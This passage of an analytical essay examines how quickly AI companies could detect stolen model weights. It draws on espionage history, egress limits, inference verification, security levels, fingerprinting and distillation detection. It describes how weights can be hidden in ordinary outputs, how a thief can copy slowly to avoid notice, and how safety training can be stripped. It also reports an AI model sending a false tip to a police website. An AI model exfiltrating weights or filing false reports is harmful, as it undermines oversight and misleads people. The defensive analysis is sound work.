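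Anthropic took longer to detect and report a less visible incident. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which it published on 9 October 2026, disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of these models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

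The police had received the tip, but it was marked as spam, so they had little reason to ask where it came from. Anthropic was running the model and was much better placed to notice. We might expect a company to watch its models especially closely during its own evaluations and internal work, so taking two months to notice is discouraging. The delay suggests that the company's records, like Google's, went unread for some time.

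Outsiders would probably find a theft of weights harder to notice than either incident. Hugging Face had an attack on its own network to investigate, and the Philadelphia police received a message. If someone copied a model's weights to a private server, other organizations would see nothing wrong on their own systems unless the thief had broken into those too. The first warning would have to come from the AI company's staff or from someone who knew what the thief was doing.

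## What the delays suggest about stolen model weights

A spy could memorize part of a bomb design or photograph a blueprint, but not a frontier model's weights, which take up terabytes. RAND (2024), an American research organization that interviewed 32 experts for its study *Securing AI Model Weights*, expects this size to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. The Boeing hackers claimed to have taken 65 gigabytes of C-17 files, and the intruder at the Australian contractor took about 30. A one-terabyte model is more than 15 times the size of the larger theft.

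### A very large file on the network

Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at one megabit a second. A company can limit how fast the machines that hold its weights send data out, and investigate anything that exceeds the limit. A lower limit forces a thief to stay in the network longer, which gives the company more chances to notice.

However, the F-35's contractors took months to notice the theft of several terabytes, so even a large theft is not always discovered quickly. Detection is also harder in one way for AI companies than for aircraft makers, because AI companies send out a lot of data on purpose. The servers that answer customers' questions hold the weights and have to be connected to the outside world. AI companies' data centres often exchange hundreds of gigabytes a day with users, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025),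 in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

Thefts of model weights can be sorted by speed. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, so the company's security team may be able to stop it. A slow one takes months or years, and the model may no longer be valuable by the time the thief has all of it.

Rinberg and colleagues want to force thieves to steal model weights slowly. They consider an attacker who controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers to customers. As a defence, a separate, trusted computer reruns the model on the same question with the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices, and checks whether the model would have given the same answer. Even without tampering, two runs can differ slightly because of how the hardware does arithmetic, so the method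 estimates how likely each word was.

In a test on an open model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the amount of data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the normal amount. The minimum time to steal a one-terabyte model from servers that send out about a terabyte a day would rise from about one day to more than 200.

This is a strong result for one route, but the method does not address a thief who steals a backup or breaks into the computers where the company develops its models. It also flags software bugs, which is useful to engineers, but security staff would have to work out which alarms were unrelated to theft. Google's staff had plenty of data on Linwei Ding's uploads and did not look at it for 19 months.

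### Who can copy the weights

Logs of who opened the weights could be much easier to check than Google's upload logs, because few jobs require an employee to read the whole file, and RAND recommends interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it. If a company allowed ten full copies of its weights a day, for example, someone could call the person responsible for each one.

That only works if the weights are in a few well-guarded places. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own computers and laptops, though this would probably become less common. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry working out how to protect AI companies from the most capable states.

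Companies also need copies of the weights in the data centres that serve their customers, and other firms own some of those centres. Every copy is identical unless the company marks it, so a stolen file may not show where it was taken from, a problem the Air Force also had with the F-35.

Governments protect secrets partly by vetting people and telling each of them as little as possible. Thiergart doubts that AI companies can simply copy this. They rely on many foreign engineers they could not replace, American security clearances take too long, and strict limits on sharing information would slow research too much. Thiergart also wants companies to treat their own AI systems as possible insider threats, which gives them more to monitor.

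AI companies have begun to guard against insiders. Constantin (2026), relaying a Financial Times report in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and restricts movement within its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. The company evidently caught some of these applicants, but it cannot know how many it missed.

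### How well protected the companies are

RAND grades the protection of weights on five security levels. Rinberg and colleagues summarize them by the attackers that a company at each level could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | most professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
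| SL4 | most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. They seem to have advanced by at most about one level since then. According to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Another account of the same report puts both below SL3 (Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, called this "well below what you need to protect against a highly capable nation-state actor".

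Anthropic fairly objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, but the company had said something similar itself. In an August risk report, it described sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer met the standard of defending against these attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, also puts the industry at roughly SL3.

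The levels describe how well a company can keep thieves out. A company that is poor at that could still notice a theft quickly, but probably not if the thief were a state, since Mandiant's figures suggest that the attackers who are hardest to stop also tend to be the hardest to notice.

### A source on the other side

People who knew something about the thief's side raised nearly all the alarms about stolen designs, and such people could also raise the alarm about stolen weights. An official who knows that his government has a stolen American model can tell the CIA, regardless of how the model was stolen.

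There may be fewer such officials, however. A stolen aircraft design has to pass through design bureaus and factories before it is useful. A small team with a suitable data centre could run a stolen model, so fewer people would need to know where it came from. A state that shared the model widely among its own companies would run a greater risk of exposure. Vladimir Vetrov could reveal so much because his job was to evaluate what Soviet spies had sent home for industry.

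AI companies can't recruit spies in foreign ministries, so they depend on governments for this kind of warning. The warning also has to reach them quickly, and in the Australian case legal procedures delayed it by about three months. Former intelligence officers on a company's staff may help shorten such delays, since they know whom to call.

### Recognizing a model by its answers

A fourth bomber over Moscow revealed that the Soviets had copied the B-29. Selling a stolen model might also expose the theft, because models have patterns of behavior that are hard to hide. Researchers use these patterns for model fingerprinting, which tests whether one model is the same as another or derived from it.

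Some fingerprints compare the weights directly. These can be very reliable, but the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) notes that they typically require access to the suspect's weights, which a thief is unlikely to hand over. Others compare the two models' internal activity as they process the same text. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal pattern associated with refusing a request, and correctly matched all 76 modified models in its test to six original families. According to *FNF* (2026), another such method works even if someone has repackaged the stolen weights in a model with a different architecture.

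An outsider usually sees only a model's answers, but these can be enough to identify it. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models for trivial one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. Each model picks some numbers more often than others, and the pattern of answers identifies it. One company's flagship product, sold under its own brand, was indistinguishable from a freely available Qwen model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Using an open model is not theft, but the same test might reveal a stolen one.

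In a larger test described in *DistDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell 115 known models apart when the settings that control the randomness of their answers were hidden. They asked each model 20 questions four times and compared the spread of its answers with stored samples. Matching each model to the nearest sample identified it correctly 81% of the time, and a trained classifier raised this to 90%.

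These figures are impressive, but they overstate how well the method would detect theft, because the right answer was always on the list. An AI company examining a rival's product would need to know how often the test wrongly matches an unrelated model to its own.

Related models can also look alike without sharing any weights. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 32 open models 250 prompts and listed the 20 most probable next words or word fragments from each model for each prompt. To measure the similarity of two models, it divided the number of entries their lists shared by the number of distinct entries across both lists, then averaged the results over the prompts. The corrected score subtracts the overlap that would arise from shared vocabulary alone.

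| Relationship between the two models | Similarity | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same training data and recipe, separate weights | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| One is a further-trained version of the other | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models trained separately on the same data with the same recipe were at least as similar to each other as a model and its descendant. The first two rows are based on three pairs each, so the order might change with more data, but a high score does not prove that anyone copied weights. When used to identify a model's parent, the method ranked the true parent first in only one of five cases, though always in the top two. An unaltered copy would be easier to spot, since a model that had only been compressed scored between 0.82 and 0.92 against the original.

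All of these tests depend on being able to query the suspect model. *Stemma* (2026), another test that works from answers alone, states this condition and also assumes that the model's owner has not adapted it to defeat the test. An intelligence agency that used a stolen model to write code or analyse intercepted messages would have no reason to give outsiders access, and without access investigators could not use even a perfect fingerprint.

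Nuclear weapons were harder to hide. China had to test its warheads, and American analysts could estimate the size of the explosions from abroad. A data centre running a stolen model may look the same as one running a legitimate model, and the thief can use the model for years without doing anything as easy to detect as a nuclear test.

### Distillation as the other explanation

Even if a rival sells a suspiciously similar model, it may have used distillation rather than stolen weights. Distillation requires only the other model's answers and is often legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

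Distillation without permission is also common. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). If a new Chinese model behaves like Claude, distillation is therefore a more likely reason than theft of the weights. As with the W88, the resemblance would be weak evidence of theft because the developer could have achieved it another way.

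Researchers can sometimes show that distillation took place. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, whose authors include an OpenAI employee, compare a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. They take answers written by a possible teacher and measure how surprising each version finds them. The score is

ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(suspect),

where ℓ is the average negative log-probability of each token, or word fragment, in the teacher's answer. A high score means that the suspect finds the teacher's style more natural than the earlier version did, which suggests that it has been learning from that teacher in the meantime.

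The method picked the right teacher almost every time for 19 models that the researchers had distilled themselves. It also chose correctly from ten candidates for all seven real models they tried whose teacher was DeepSeek-R1. But these results required the teacher's reasoning, the long working-out such a model writes before it answers. When the researchers used only the final answers, accuracy for the DeepSeek-R1 group fell to zero. Many commercial models hide or only summarize their reasoning, so an outsider could not run the more accurate version of the test on them.

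Rawat and colleagues also had difficulty deciding how high a score must be to count as evidence. A threshold that correctly classified 85.5% of the laboratory cases was only 53.6% accurate on the real models until they recalibrated it. They warn that their findings about particular companies are preliminary because many modern models have already been trained partly on each other's output.

A company can make its output easier to trace by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but a test can find. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes one meant for stolen weights. When a new model was distilled from the marked one, the test found the watermark in about 80% of the new model's texts, compared with just over 1% for models distilled from an unmarked model. A few flagged texts would be strong evidence that the new model had learned from the marked one. *Watermark Basins*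 (2026), which uses a watermark to detect distillation, reports that further training of the suspect model can weaken its test.

But a watermark that survives distillation does not show how the rival got the text it trained on. If the company's public service adds the same watermark, the rival could have paid for an account and collected the text there. A thief accused of running stolen weights might even admit to distillation, since breaking a company's terms of service is far less serious than theft.

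Better evidence would be a rival's product that reproduced the hidden reasoning of an American model, or closely matched a model its owner had never released. No customer could have seen either, so ordinary distillation could not easily explain the match. It would be comparable to finding unpublished W88 measurements in a Chinese document. Even so, the rival might have copied only a large collection of internal text rather than the weights.

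### How much a thief has gained by the time of discovery

A developer that discovered the theft of its model weights within a year would be faster than most victims in the weapons cases, but a model becomes outdated much sooner than a warhead. The important measure is the discovery delay relative to the useful life of what was stolen.

Suppose that the benefit of having the stolen material halves every h years. At time t the benefit is proportional to 2^(−t/h). Adding it up from the theft to a discovery after L years, and dividing by the total over all future time, gives the share that the thief has already enjoyed:

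1 − 2^(−L/h).

For example, an aircraft design might have a half-life of 15 years. If its owner discovers the theft after four years, the thief has had 17% of the benefit. If a model has a half-life of six months and its owner discovers the theft after one year, the thief has had 75%. The model's owner would have to discover the theft in about seven weeks to limit the thief to 17%.

Six months is a guess, but evidence from 2026 suggests it is not absurdly short. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of GPT-6 Astra, which was in use by September, at about 15% of the cost per task, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves in a little over three months.

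| Discovery after | Aircraft design (h = 15) | Model (h = 0.5) | Model (h = 0.27) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 days, as with the recorder at OpenAI | under 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 122 days, the median espionage intrusion | 2% | 37% | 58% |
| 1 year | 5% | 75% | 92% |
| 19 months, as with Ding | 7% | 89% | 98% |
| 2½ years, the shortest estimate for William Bell | 11% | 97% | over 99% |
| 4 years | 17% | over 99% | over 99% |

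These percentages are illustrative, and the last column probably exaggerates how quickly a stolen model loses its value. Falling prices matter most to someone who could buy an equally good model elsewhere. A state without access to the best American models would have to build or download an alternative, and the best freely available models are some months behind the frontier. For such a state, six months seems a more reasonable half-life for the stolen model's value.

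The United States discovered Bell's espionage late, even though it had a well-placed source in Polish intelligence before Bell sold his first report. A similar delay in discovering the theft of model weights would let the thief get nearly all the benefit of the model.

On the other hand, the calculation overstates the benefit to the thief who stole the aircraft design. He gains nothing until someone has built the aircraft, which can take longer than four years, while a thief with enough computers can use a stolen model the day he has all of it. The difference is therefore larger than the gap between 17% and 75%.

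Some uses of a stolen model would stay valuable for longer. Thiergart notes that a thief can remove the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. For a thief who wants help with a biological weapon, it hardly matters that a better model has since come out. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that defences against biological threats take longer to develop and deploy than those against cyberattacks. If the model's value for this use halved every three years, a thief discovered after one year would have had 21% of the benefit. Most of the danger would still lie ahead, and the owner could not take the weights back.

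A short half-life also makes limits on outbound traffic more useful, even if nobody notices the theft. If a thief needs 93 days to copy a model with a half-life of six months, the model loses 30% of its value before he has the complete file. If he needs 200 days, it loses 53%. Slow copying would have done much less to protect an aircraft design, which would have lost only about 2% of its value in 200 days.

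Late discovery can still be very valuable to a company that keeps making new models, because an undetected intruder may steal those too. Finding the intruder after a year would not save much of the first model's value, but it could protect later models.

### What the nuclear comparison gets right

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a much faster discovery. In it, Chinese spies steal an American company's best model in early 2027. An AI system monitoring the company's network detects the unusual transfer the same morning, and the company's leaders tell the White House.

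This is plausible for a fast theft. A terabyte leaving in a few hours should stand out, and an AI system could investigate hundreds of alarms a day that human staff would have to ignore. But companies do not yet seem to use AI this thoroughly. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes some of the best models, took about two months to detect and report a false police tip sent by one of its own models. A theft spread over months would also give the monitoring system much less to detect on any one day. In the scenario, as in most of the historical cases, detection comes too late to keep the secret.

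The 2021 forum essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes weak wartime counterintelligence against the atomic spies partly to the work being split among several agencies, and partly to the Manhattan Project needing talent too much to be choosy about hiring. Thiergart's remarks about foreign engineers suggest that AI companies face a similar hiring constraint.

The point about divided agencies fits the record less well. The larger obstacle was that nobody could read the Soviet cables until after the war, which would have hindered a single agency too. For AI companies, better cooperation with governments would mainly help after someone had noticed signs of a theft.

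The comparison with Los Alamos works better for training methods and model architectures than for weights. Thiergart warns that an important improvement in training may be only a few lines of code, and RAND observes that an engineer can carry a model's architecture out in his head. Limits on outbound traffic would not stop such thefts, and an inventory of files would show nothing missing. A company that lost its training methods this way might have to wait for someone on the other side to talk, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.
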